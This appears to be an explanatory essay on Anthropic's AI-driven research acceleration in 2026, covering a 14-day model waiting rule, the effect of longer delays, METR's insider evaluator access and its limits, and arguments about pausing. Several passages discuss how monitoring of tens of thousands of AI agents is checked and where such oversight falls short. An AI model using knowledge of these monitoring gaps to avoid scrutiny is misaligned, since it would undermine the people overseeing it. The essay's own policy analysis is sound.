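The two-week rule would slow capabilities work only slightly, though. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last, capabilities researchers who work with the old model for 14 extra days lose a little over one day's progress. Three new internal models arrived about six weeks apart in the summer and autumn of 2026. At that rate, the slowdown would be about 3%.

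Amodei recommends that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before capabilities researchers can use a new model. With a 90-day wait and a new model every six weeks, these researchers would always be about two models behind and would work about 17% more slowly. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

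The six-week delay could have a larger effect, though it postpones only one stage of one model's development. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, the company would have lost only as much progress as it used to make in about twelve weeks. In the preceding year, the speed-up had gained it about 52 weeks of progress at that old pace.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides both when its safeguards are good enough to resume and which projects count as safety work, exempt from the 14-day rule. The post notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It concedes that some delay probably took place, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

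### What evaluators inside the company can check

The evaluators Amodei promised in September could settle some of these doubts. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the removed material.

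METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit at this level, is reviewing the part of the August Risk Report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

With this access, METR could compare the original training schedule with the actual one, check whether staff follow the 14-day rule, and look at how Anthropic classifies safety work. It could also publish safety's monthly share of compute, which would be far more useful than a figure for one week. But six people can examine only a tiny fraction of what tens of thousands of agents do, so they would mostly be testing Anthropic's monitoring systems and reading its records.

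The outside evaluators' independence is also limited, since Anthropic chooses them. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Disputes over publication are likely to continue, because details that show how risky a model is can also be trade secrets. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but concludes that the labs have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

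METR's November assessment of acceleration was a separate project that began earlier, as McCandlish explained in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. It is the clearest example so far of what outside access can do, because it gave an estimate with a range, whereas Anthropic's August report gave only an upper limit.

Access would have more effect if findings had consequences. IFP, an American think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI R&D would pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that work to safety research or to new applications of existing models. A report that Anthropic had doubled its pace could then trigger a shift of chips and staff, whereas without such a rule the company decides how to respond.

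### Is it bad, is it Anthropic's doing, and could Anthropic have prevented it?

People arguing about Anthropic often treat these three judgements as one. Someone can believe that AI is improving dangerously fast and that Anthropic contributed, but still think the company would have achieved nothing by holding back.

Coxon and Amodei largely agree that the present pace is dangerous. The argument against slowing down is that slower progress also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The speed-up is easier to defend if safety keeps pace. The evidence so far suggests that Claude helps a great deal with measurable safety problems, less with those that are harder to measure, and hardly at all with legislation. On balance, the faster pace has probably made the risks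 harder to manage.

If METR is right that most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from the use of AI, Anthropic is clearly responsible for a large part of its own acceleration. It is responsible for less of the acceleration elsewhere, because OpenAI and Google were already building coding agents, though Anthropic's success probably made them move sooner.

The effect of abstaining is much harder to judge. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest competitor and two years away from a dangerous capability. If Anthropic stopped, the competitor would get there after 27 months. The competitor might take longer if some of its speed had come from chasing Anthropic, or less time if it hired Anthropic's researchers. The capability would arrive a few months later, and a different company would be in charge of the most capable model. Whether that would be better depends on how much more careful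 Anthropic is than its competitor, which nobody has measured.

The answer also depends on how many competitors there are. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, a slowdown by these two would matter a lot, and Anthropic's first premise is weaker than it looks. Governments are also an obstacle to a slowdown. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

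Anthropic's position on a coordinated pause is not entirely clear. In June it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. In November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. He may have meant only an indefinite pause, or one that China doesn't join. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, competitors' behaviour is not the real reason for continuing.

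Anthropic could also have slowed down without stopping. It could have reserved each new model for safety work for two months, given safety a larger share of its compute or postponed training earlier. Any of these would have reduced its lead, but a company that is slightly behind can still study capable models and influence others. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. The company still remained at the frontier. Its argument against pausing alone therefore doesn't rule out waiting much longer than 14 days.
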